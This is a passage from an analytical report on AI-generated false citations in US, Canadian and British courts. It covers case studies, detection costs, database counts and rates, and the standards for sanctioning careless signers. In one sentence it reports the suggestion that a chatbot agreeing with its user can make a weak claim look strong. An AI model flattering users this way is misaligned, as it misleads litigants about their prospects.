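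The cases involved 129 firms, including two government offices, and some cases involved more than one firm. Half of the firms (65) were lawyers practicing alone, and another 40% (51) had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 had more than 25. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The rest were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law, which do not fit that division. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days.

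The court records identified the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT or a product built on it appeared in 18 of those 34. Research tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis appeared in up to ten, even though lawyers buy those tools to find real law.

These figures describe the known cases and do not show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file a false citation than one in a large firm. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so most cases would probably come from them even if every lawyer ran the same risk. Comparing the risks would require the number of filings each group makes with AI, which nobody has counted. Similarly, ChatGPT may lead the list of tools only because more lawyers use it. Still, there are reasons to think that small practices are more exposed. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, too little support staff, and, for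 lawyers who work alone, having nobody to take over when they are ill or caring for someone.

False citations can get past even large firms, which have more people to check a brief. In April 2026 this happened to Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in the United States, which was working for officials from the British Virgin Islands in the bankruptcy of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported that the errors were in an emergency motion, a request for a quick ruling. The firm's three-page list of corrections covered about three dozen errors, many of them invented passages attributed to real cases, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

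Sullivan & Cromwell had the precautions that courts recommend. Before using AI tools, its lawyers had to take a course where they were told to "trust nothing and verify everything". Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the apology, told the judge that the firm's policies had not been followed. Mukunda (2026) noted in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a second review also failed. The firm has not said publicly which tool it used or why the reviewers missed so many errors. Each person who handled the motion may have expected another to verify it, as in the smaller firms, but the published accounts don't confirm this.

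In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that an Assistant US Attorney, a lawyer for the federal government, had used AI to draft a brief and had not verified it. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what real cases had decided. The court concluded that he had submitted it knowingly and had then shown a lack of candor.

### People without lawyers

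Pfefferkorn's main analysis excluded litigants without a lawyer, whom US courts call "pro se". The same download from Charlotin's database contained 160 US cases involving them and 114 involving lawyers, so pro se litigants were responsible for more than half of the known American cases.

Most people who represent themselves do so because they cannot afford a lawyer. Lou and Shin cite estimates that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. A person who wants to sue in federal court must identify a legal basis for the court's power to hear the case, state enough facts to avoid early dismissal and follow procedural rules that vary with the type of claim. The filing fee is $405. A chatbot will explain these requirements and draft the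 complaint at little or no cost, and many people have no other realistic source of help.

Litigants without lawyers have a much harder time checking a draft than lawyers do. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or that signing a filing makes them responsible for its contents. Commercial databases are expensive, and the free ones have gaps, so a failed search does not prove that a case is fake. Even if they find the right opinion, they may not be able to tell the court's decision from its summary of the losing side's argument. A lawyer may doubt a surprising holding because it contradicts what they know of the field, but a litigant without that knowledge will find it especially hard to doubt an invented case that confirms what they already believed about the law. Litigants' questions may also lead the chatbot to make more errors, as Lou and Shin argued.

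These difficulties make a first false citation easier to excuse when it comes from an unrepresented litigant than from a lawyer, though courts still penalize some of these litigants. Judges had recently warned or sanctioned workers representing themselves in more than a dozen suits against employers including Dell and Fox News, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

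### More access to courts, and more work for opponents

The number of people who sue without a lawyer has grown quickly since chatbots became available. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases with an unrepresented party stayed near 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth was in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to tell a well-organized story, with essentially none in patent and securities cases. AI-detection software that Shah and Levy ran on a sample of 1,600 complaints flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

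Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that other causes could explain the growth. Household debt was rising, people who cannot pay their debts cannot pay lawyers either, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back their enforcement work on behalf of such people. It also calls detection software unreliable, because the benchmark Shah and Levy relied on did not include legal text and such programs often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI-generated text.

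The software flagged only one of the 800 documents from before ChatGPT, so the objection about false alarms is weak. The objection about causes is stronger, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the growth. Still, the timing suggests that AI is at least part of the explanation. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analyzed about 2.8 million federal cases and found that the share of unrepresented plaintiffs rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterward. The proportion of these plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42% to 36%. If hardship alone explained the growth, that proportion would probably have risen, although many people in debt do not qualify for a waiver.

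Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints that had signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The signs were unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that AI systems overuse. They cannot prove that a particular plaintiff used AI, but complaints that combined them became much more common after 2022. The table covers only complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court's standard form, in civil rights cases and a broad group of cases under other federal statutes.

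| | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissals, among closed cases | 61% | 54% |
| Cases over before the defendant answered, among closed cases | 48% | 39% |
| Plaintiff victories, among clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in victories is small enough to be chance. The other differences are harder to dismiss, and the difference in citations matters most for false citations. At these medians, a 5,000-word complaint has 30 citations instead of 22, and an opponent may have to look up all of them. The extra citations do not seem to help the plaintiffs. A federal complaint survives if it states facts that make the claim plausible, and citations cannot supply those facts. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the dismissals may also occur because cheap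 drafting brings in weaker cases and because a chatbot that agrees with its user can make a weak claim look strong. The study's data cannot separate these explanations. The data also do not include a count of false citations, so the study does not show that false citations caused any of the dismissals.

Opponents complain about the wasted time and money that Castel described in *Mata*. Lawyers for companies that collect mortgage payments describe a wave of self-filed suits with fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected (Lee 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*). Canadian judges find filings from unrepresented parties cleaner than before, but also longer and harder to verify (Mach 2026, *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*). In October 2026 Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned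 in a ruling that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). By the second quarter of 2025, according to Shah and Levy, self-filed US cases were generating more than two and a half times as many docket entries in their first 180 days as before chatbots. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that takes up a court's time, and often the other side's.

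In return, unrepresented litigants have mostly gained entry to the courts. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which unrepresented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Levy told MLex for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that victories are still "very, very, very rare". Georgetown Law's response is more hopeful and points to figures in Shah and Levy's data that suggest slightly fewer losses and more settlements than before ChatGPT. Entry has some value even without better odds, because more people win if more people sue and the success rate stays the same. Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing can matter even to someone who goes on to lose.

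Cohen-Sasson argues against banning unrepresented litigants from using AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would take help away from people with good claims. That argument doesn't apply to false citations. An invented case wastes the opponent's time and gives the plaintiff nothing a court can act on, so a tool that left out invented cases would reduce the burden without keeping anyone out of court.

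## How opponents and courts find false citations, and what happens when they do not

A lawyer answering a brief usually looks up the main cases it cites to see how strong they are and whether their facts differ too much to be relevant. Many false citations are discovered at this point, as when Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases in *Mata*. Judges and their staff find others while preparing to rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the opponent often makes the discovery and the judge sometimes does. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Denver found nonexistent cases cited in a brief by a Maryland lawyer who was suing Frontier Airlines on her own behalf. ChatGPT had made up seven citations.

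### Lacey v. State Farm

An order filed in May 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) shows the search step by step. Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm and wanted internal documents that the company was withholding as privileged, or legally confidential. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the judge.

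Lacey's brief reached Wilner around noon on April 14. Its authorities interested him, so he looked them up on Westlaw. The brief quoted a long sentence from *National Steel Products*, a real California decision, saying that an insurer's claims files are mostly not privileged. Wilner read the opinion, and the sentence was not in it. The brief also cited *Booth v. Allstate* for the rule that an insurer cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Wilner entered the citation and found no such case, then searched the California and Ninth Circuit databases for any decision with both names in its title and found none.

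Wilner emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. to ask about the two citations. Two hours later they sent a version without *Booth* and with a genuine sentence from *National Steel Products*, though with the wrong pincite. Their email thanked him and said the two errors were inadvertent. About half a dozen other errors were still in the brief. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George had used AI tools to write an outline and had sent it to K&L Gates, where colleagues who did not know AI had been used included it in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

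Wilner wrote that the brief had "affirmatively misled" him and that he had almost put the false material into an order. He found the errors because he wanted to read more. State Farm's lawyers could not have warned him in their own brief, because both sides filed at the same time. Wilner noted that the false citations were not far from the actual law, but he rejected this as an excuse. Their closeness to the law may help explain why they persuaded him, since an experienced judge has no reason to suspect a rule that sounds right.

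### What each check costs

A database search is enough to expose an invented case, but an empty result needs further checking because the filer may have mistyped a number. When Georgia's Court of Appeals doubted that a case called *Johnson v. Johnson* existed, it searched by name, by citation and by what the case had supposedly decided.

A false quotation from a real case takes longer to expose. The reader has to search the opinion for the quoted words and consider whether the filer changed a word or took the sentence from another case. To identify a misrepresented holding, the reader usually has to study the opinion and make a judgment that the filer can dispute, but sometimes a word search is enough. For example, a California brief cited *Schimmel v. Levin* on the rules for repeated summary judgment motions, which ask a court to decide a case without a trial, but the opinion never mentions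 summary judgment.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that looking up a case takes two minutes and reading enough of it to judge what it decided takes twenty. Checking a brief with 27 citations, like Lacey's, would then take 54 minutes for invented cases and nine hours for misrepresented ones, or $360 and $3,600 at $400 an hour. The opponent would have read some of the cases anyway, so the added cost is lower, but the gap between the two checks helps explain why misrepresented cases are more likely to go unnoticed.

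Looking up a citation costs far less than dealing with a false one after someone has found it. Wilner's fees for reviewing the versions of Lacey's brief, holding a hearing and writing his orders were about $26,100. State Farm's lawyers valued their work on the privilege brief and the hearing at nearly $25,000. Wilner made Lacey's two law firms pay all of the first sum and $5,000 of the second. Judges on regular salaries don't bill for this work, but it takes up their time. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources" for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

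### Whether opponents should have to check

The *Schimmel* citation comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), the case of the lawyer who had ChatGPT "enhance" his appeal briefs and never read the results. His client, leasing agent Sylvia Noland, had sued two property owners over pay and commissions and lost without a trial. Of the 23 case quotations in her opening brief, 21 were fabricated, most of them attributed to real cases.

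The owners' lawyer, Michael Yadegari, answered Noland's arguments on their merits and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered her lawyer to explain them. He had a strong reason to check at least one citation, because the briefs cited *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, which seems not to exist, to support a claim that Yadegari himself deserved sanctions.

The owners won the appeal, and the court ordered Noland's lawyer to pay it $10,000, partly because its staff had spent "excessive time" trying to track down the fabricated authorities. The court refused to make him pay the owners' legal fees because their side had not alerted it to the false citations or filed a declaration of what the fees were.

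Commentators disagreed about how much the refusal implied. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) took the ruling to mean that checking an opponent's citations is best practice and "a form of financial self-defense". LawNext's *A new wrinkle in AI hallucination cases* (2025) said only that it was perhaps the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to do so. LawNext's reading fits the opinion better, because the court did not penalize Yadegari or say that he had broken a rule, and it still awarded his clients the ordinary costs of the appeal.

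There is a reasonable case for requiring parties to check their opponents' citations. Opponents have the strongest motive to find a false citation, they often know the field, and if they miss it the judge may apply law that does not exist. But their clients would have to pay for the checking, and a lawyer could be penalized for overlooking someone else's error. An opponent without a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription might be unable to comply. Most lawyers could manage a duty to confirm that the cited cases exist, but having to verify every holding would make each side do the other's research.

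Courts can get much of the benefit of requiring lawyers to check their opponents' citations by instead making lawyers who file false citations pay the opponents who find them. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. Neither approach is reliable if both sides use AI carelessly, as they did in the Mississippi case where Judge Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides. Only the court is then left to catch false citations, and courts have also issued orders containing them.

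### Shahid v. Esaam

Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, reviewed a Georgia order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Nimat Shahid had asked to reopen her divorce. Her husband had given notice of the suit by publication, which a court may allow when a spouse cannot be found. Shahid said he had not tried hard enough to find her, but the trial judge denied her request.

The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's petition, and she appears to have drafted the order. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders. This saves the judge time, but a false citation in the winning side's papers can become part of a ruling if the judge signs without looking it up. Watkins made no finding on who, or what, had put the cases into the order.

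On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two cases. Lynch did not respond to that argument, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were to cases that did not exist or had nothing to do with the point. She cited one of them, *Johnson v. Johnson*, in asking for attorney's fees. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allowed.

The invented cases also changed the outcome of the appeal. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins canceled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing, holding that the two nonexistent cases rebutted that presumption. If Shahid had not noticed the invented cases, the order would probably have stood.

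### Two federal judges

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, had ruled on June 30 in a securities suit against CorMedix. On July 22 a defense lawyer wrote to him about errors in the ruling, and Neals withdrew it the next day. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed the errors in a letter to Neals. The ruling attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the sources it cited. It also quoted words that were not in the decisions it cited, and it stated that judges had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed.

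Both judges answered Grassley through the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, and that his chambers had issued an early draft by mistake before the usual review. He had banned such use only by word of mouth and has since put the ban in writing.

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were not in the case, attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The state pointed out errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order with a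 corrected version that carried the original date.

Wingate (2025) gave nearly the same explanation as Neals. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and the chambers had posted an early draft without reviewing it. This does not explain why the corrected version still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the case in July, but Wingate's letter of October 21 did not mention it.

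The state then asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn a later order, a preliminary injunction that kept the law blocked. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. On October 22, 2026, the court canceled the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over, citing "extraordinarily grave errors" in Wingate's orders and misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. It did not sanction Wingate or decide whether the law was constitutional. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) explains that Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. The teachers, students and others who sued have therefore lost their protection for now.

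A false citation in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief, because nobody argues against a ruling before the judge issues it. In all three cases, a party found the errors after the judge had issued the order, when it had already taken effect or was about to.

### Rules for judges' chambers

Grassley, in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, argued that judges should not be excused for blaming a clerk or an intern, just as lawyers are not excused for blaming a paralegal. The federal courts had issued interim AI guidance on July 31, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes it as a set of general suggestions that permit judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI. One suggestion is to consider whether to disclose that use.

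Neals and Wingate changed their procedures in different ways. Neals prohibits generative AI in research and drafting, while Wingate has a second clerk review every draft and requires a Westlaw printout of each cited case. Wingate's method looks better suited to catching false citations. Neals already had a ban when his intern broke it, and a ban is hard to define when, as both judges noted, the software that chambers use to check citations also contains AI. A clerk who has to print each case will notice when one can't be found, however the citation got into the draft. Misrepresented holdings will still get through unless somebody reads the printouts.

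### Invented cases in legal databases

When a judge penalizes a lawyer for citing an invented case, the opinion often names the case, and legal databases then publish that name with the opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) traces how the databases have dealt with this. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his *Mata* opinion, with a watermarked warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the whole text and turned its citations into links. Within a few days, both had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image that has no links and cannot be searched.

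Lexis and Westlaw now leave false citations in court opinions, put a notice at the top and try not to link the citations. Both have occasionally linked a fake case name to the real case at the same volume and page, which could make the fake look genuine. Lexis is adding a pink warning triangle to these opinions and plans to explain the type of error in each suspect citation. On June 5, 2026, Lexis had notices on 889 opinions and Westlaw had them on 797.

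False law does not seem to have spread from *Varghese*. By June 2026, later decisions had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count, but the only other court to have cited *Varghese* was the Fifth Circuit, which used it in *Fletcher* as an example of the danger. This is weak evidence about less famous invented cases, which a reader is less likely to recognize. An AI research tool might also retrieve the paragraph that describes an invented case without the notice at the top of the opinion.

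Rulings that rely on a false citation are a greater risk. Judges Neals and Wingate both took theirs off the public docket so that nobody would cite them, but this also hid the errors. The public could still read Wingate's original order only because the state had attached a copy to a motion, and the Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that the state had done so. A warning notice would have discouraged people from citing the order while keeping it available. Westlaw's current wording would not fit because it says that the unverified citations are "not attributable to the Court".

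A database can mark only the false citations that someone has found. The two in the *Shahid* order were discovered because the losing party looked them up and appealed, and many people who lose in a trial court do neither. Nobody knows how many similar orders are still in force, so any count of these incidents can't be assumed complete.

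## How often it happens and what the counts can show

Most published figures for AI-made false citations come from Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases database. Charlotin started it in April 2025 because he found little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026.

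### What the database records

Charlotin lists court decisions, not filings. The court or tribunal must have discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. He leaves out error-free filings drafted with AI, and false citations with no apparent connection to it. Most entries concern citations, but invented exhibits also count. He finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them.

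Each entry gives the court, the date, the kind of party who used AI, the tool, the error, the outcome and any fine. Charlotin divides errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented material, and one entry can contain all three. In October 2026, Demir reported that 933 of the 2,203 entries, or 42%, involved citing a real authority for something it does not support.

The 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026 cover 11 days of decisions. The United States accounts for 43, Canada for six and the United Kingdom for one. Unrepresented litigants were responsible in 30 entries and lawyers in 20, including one in which a judge was also responsible. Six entries name the AI tool, five are marked "Unidentified" and 39 are marked "Implied", which apparently means that the decision suggests AI use without establishing it.

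In most entries, then, AI use is an inference. The inference is usually safe because invented cases were rare before language models, although Liu and colleagues mention one in a Puerto Rico federal court in 2009. But it can be wrong. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. She admitted that she had not checked the brief properly but denied that generative AI had written the section citing them, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system responsible.

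Simple mistakes in recording cases seem to be uncommon. Pfefferkorn checked 117 American entries for Stanford CIS (2025) and found two that involved unrepresented litigants instead of lawyers, and one duplicate.

According to UNC Law Library, 1,058 entries in Charlotin's database, about 70% of the total, were American at the start of June 2026. About 60% of these involved unrepresented litigants and 40% involved lawyers. Federal courts had issued around 720 of the decisions and state courts around 340. LexisNexis had put warning notices on 673 federal decisions, and Westlaw on 645. The three federal counts are fairly close, so Charlotin has probably missed few such federal decisions that the commercial databases contain. The 70% figure overstates the American share of the problem because US court records are easier to get than most.

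### Rising totals and falling quarterly counts

The database grew quickly from the start. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) described cases from 12 countries, with more than 30 added in May 2025 alone. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reported that the oldest entry was a ruling against a plaintiff without a lawyer, issued eight days before *Mata*. Social Science Space used the data to show strong growth through mid-December 2025, but warned that Charlotin had not openly documented how he collected it. In April 2026, Charlotin said in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that ten cases had recently come from ten courts in a single day and that the rate was still increasing.

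| Date | Total cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| June 8, 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| About mid-December 2025 | 719 | Social Science Space |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| End of May 2026 | 1,522 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Yet in November, Robert reported that the number of cases seemed to be decreasing. The two statements are compatible, because the total is cumulative and rises with every new case, even when new cases arrive more slowly than before. Robert's quarterly figures show the slowdown:

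| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October 1 to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

These figures group cases by the date of the decision, not the date Charlotin added them. They sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Demir's October figures, with 1,264 cases from 2026, leave almost the same number, 939. Since the database held only 719 cases in mid-December 2025, Charlotin must have added most of the other 225 cases months after the courts decided them.

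Such late additions make the most recent quarters look too low, but the published totals allow a rough correction. At the end of May 2026 the database contained 1,522 decisions. By November it contained about 1,690 dated before the end of May, assuming that the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, so about 170 had been missing in May. If the same number were missing in November, and all of them date from July or later, the period from July 1 to November 23 would have about 660 cases instead of 493. That would be 4.5 a day, compared with 5.0 in the first half of the year, and the apparent fall of about a third would shrink to less than a tenth.

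The steep growth of 2025 has therefore stopped, but it is too early to say that cases have fallen much. The fourth-quarter drop is especially weak evidence because Charlotin has had the least time to find those decisions. His April remark also fits the figures, since the first quarter of 2026 was the highest of the year.

Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, and GPT-5.1's poor result does not refute it, because newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1. Filers may also have become more careful. Judges who see invented cases every week may have stopped writing about each one, which would lower the count even if the number of false citations did not fall. The quarterly figures cannot separate these explanations.

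### The British count

The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* on October 28, 2026, that his collection had reached 100 entries. In February 2025, he knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem.

Lee's criteria are looser than Charlotin's. He includes suspected and disputed AI errors as well as confirmed ones, along with related false citations, and he warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. He also counts research entries, which are not always separate judgments. A hundred British entries and about a thousand American ones therefore don't show that the problem is ten times as large in the United States, where people also file many more lawsuits.

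Unrepresented litigants account for 64% of Lee's entries and lawyers for 18%. The remaining 18% are mixed or unclear, often because it is hard to tell whether an adviser who prepared a document was a lawyer. The share of lawyers is small partly because many entries come from tribunals where people often appear without a lawyer. In Lee's provisional split by court, the Employment Tribunal accounts for 24% of entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21% and the High Court for 17%.

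A third count covers more than false citations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one in which a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. That case involved no false citation, so the Bureau's 25 cannot be compared directly with Lee's 100.

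### A rough rate for US federal courts

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He would benefit if people thought the problem was bigger, because he has developed a citation checker from the database and offers demonstrations of it. A rough calculation for the federal courts supports his view, but it covers only detected cases.

The database has 897 decisions from the first half of 2026. US federal courts issued about 47% of all entries up to June and 24 of the 50 newest, so they probably issued about 420 of the 897. At that pace, they would issue about 850 in a year. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) records 359,059 new federal civil cases in the 12 months to June 30, 2026. That is roughly one recorded incident for every 420 new civil cases, or 0.24%.

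The calculation assumes that the federal share stayed the same and that the second half of the year resembles the first. It treats every incident as part of a civil case in a trial court, although a few arose in appeals, bankruptcies or criminal cases. It also compares decisions with cases filed in roughly the same period, but many of the decisions concern older lawsuits.

The number of new cases was also unusually high. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) shows that petitions challenging immigration detention had risen to about 86 times their level a year earlier. Using the 303,563 civil cases that U.S. Courts reported for the 2025 fiscal year instead gives one incident for every 360 cases, so the surge in immigration petitions changes the estimate only a little.

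The rate is much higher for people without lawyers. If they are responsible for 60% of federal incidents, as they are for American entries overall, they account for about 510 a year. Shah and Levy counted 41,490 federal cases with an unrepresented party in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, so the rate would be about one incident per 80 cases. The same method gives about one per 600 for cases where both sides had lawyers.

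These rates don't measure how often AI-assisted drafting goes wrong, because they are based on all cases, most of which may not have involved AI. Nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. Shah and Levy's software flagged AI drafting in 18% of sampled federal complaints from early 2026. If the same share of all federal cases involved AI drafting, there would be about one recorded incident for every 75 cases that involved it. But Cohen-Sasson put the share at 13.9% for complaints that unrepresented plaintiffs wrote without a court form, in two categories of cases since ChatGPT's release.

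Measurements in state courts are even less certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be confident that AI was involved. But in their tests, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so the estimate of one in 75 is little better than a guess.

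Even so, it is far below what the experiment with ChatGPT models suggests. At GPT-5.1's error rate, about three-quarters of briefs with 20 citations would contain a false one. Part of the gap exists because many real filings have fewer citations, many people use newer models or tools that can search, and some filers remove the false citations before a court sees them. The rest is false citations that nobody caught or wrote about, and the count can't show how large that part is.

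### What goes unrecorded

The counts probably miss the most cases in state trial courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* puts the number of new state civil cases in 2023 at 12.5 million, about 40 times the federal number in a year. But only a third of the American entries come from state courts, and most of those come from appeals. Of the 19 state decisions among the 50 newest entries in May, at least 17 came from appellate or state supreme courts. False citations must be somewhat less frequent in state trial cases, because a simple debt or eviction case may involve no legal citations at all. However, trial judges often rule aloud or in short orders that never reach a searchable database, so Charlotin would find no record of a false citation in such a case.

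This also explains why similar data can produce a much lower rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented incidents with 40 million US cases since January 2023 and gets a rate of one in 41,000. Most of those cases were presumably in state courts, where incidents seldom enter the record, and many date from before chatbots were in common use. Clio acknowledges that the real number is almost certainly higher because both the opponent and the judge miss some false citations.

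False citations can go unrecorded in federal court too. The parties may settle before anyone checks the citation, or the judge may ignore it and decide the case on other grounds. Misrepresented authorities are the most likely to be missed, so their true share may well be above 42%.

Judges and opponents who have read about *Mata* also have a reason to look up an unfamiliar case, which a judge in early 2023 did not. The resulting decisions have become easier to find too, because Westlaw now has a subject heading for lawyers' use of AI, with 54 entries by June 2026. Better detection therefore probably explains part of the growth since 2023. If judges were still becoming more alert in 2026, a flat count would be a sign that false citations had become less common.

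Oliver Roberts has proposed that US courts report every AI-related sanction to their central administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would capture unpublished penalties, but it would miss the many cases that end in a warning or no penalty, and it would not supply a denominator for calculating a rate. A better way to measure the rate would be to draw a random sample of filings, including some from state trial courts, and check every citation in them. That would be expensive, but it would also find errors that the judge and the opponent missed.

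## What the law requires of a signer, and when carelessness is enough for a sanction

US federal courts punish false citations with powers they had long before chatbots existed. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief can usually choose among several of these powers. Some require only that the filer failed to check the citation, while others require bad faith, meaning a dishonest or improper purpose. Bad faith is hard to prove against a lawyer who simply trusted a chatbot.

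### The powers of US federal courts

Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a paper filed in a federal trial court, lawyer or not, to make a reasonable inquiry first. The test is objective. The judge compares what the signer did with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, so an honest belief that the cases were real is no defense for a lawyer who never looked them up. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), another case about a citation from ChatGPT, the federal appeals court for New York (the Second Circuit) held that Rule 11 requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on.

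An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must send the signer the motion and wait 21 days before filing it. If the signer withdraws the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. A judge can also start the process with a show-cause order, and the signer then has no right to avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 expected judges to do this mainly for conduct "akin to a contempt of court", and appeals courts disagree about whether such sanctions therefore require bad faith. The Second Circuit, in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), required it when the signer had no chance to withdraw the paper. The First Circuit, in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), did not, because the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is the same whether the opponent or the judge raises the breach.

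| Power | State of mind it requires | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Carelessness is enough | Penalties, training, the opponent's legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own motion | Carelessness in some circuits, bad faith or something close to it in others | Penalties and training, but not the opponent's fees |
| Appellate Rule 38 (frivolous appeals) | None in some circuits, recklessness in others | Fees and up to double costs for the side defending the appeal |
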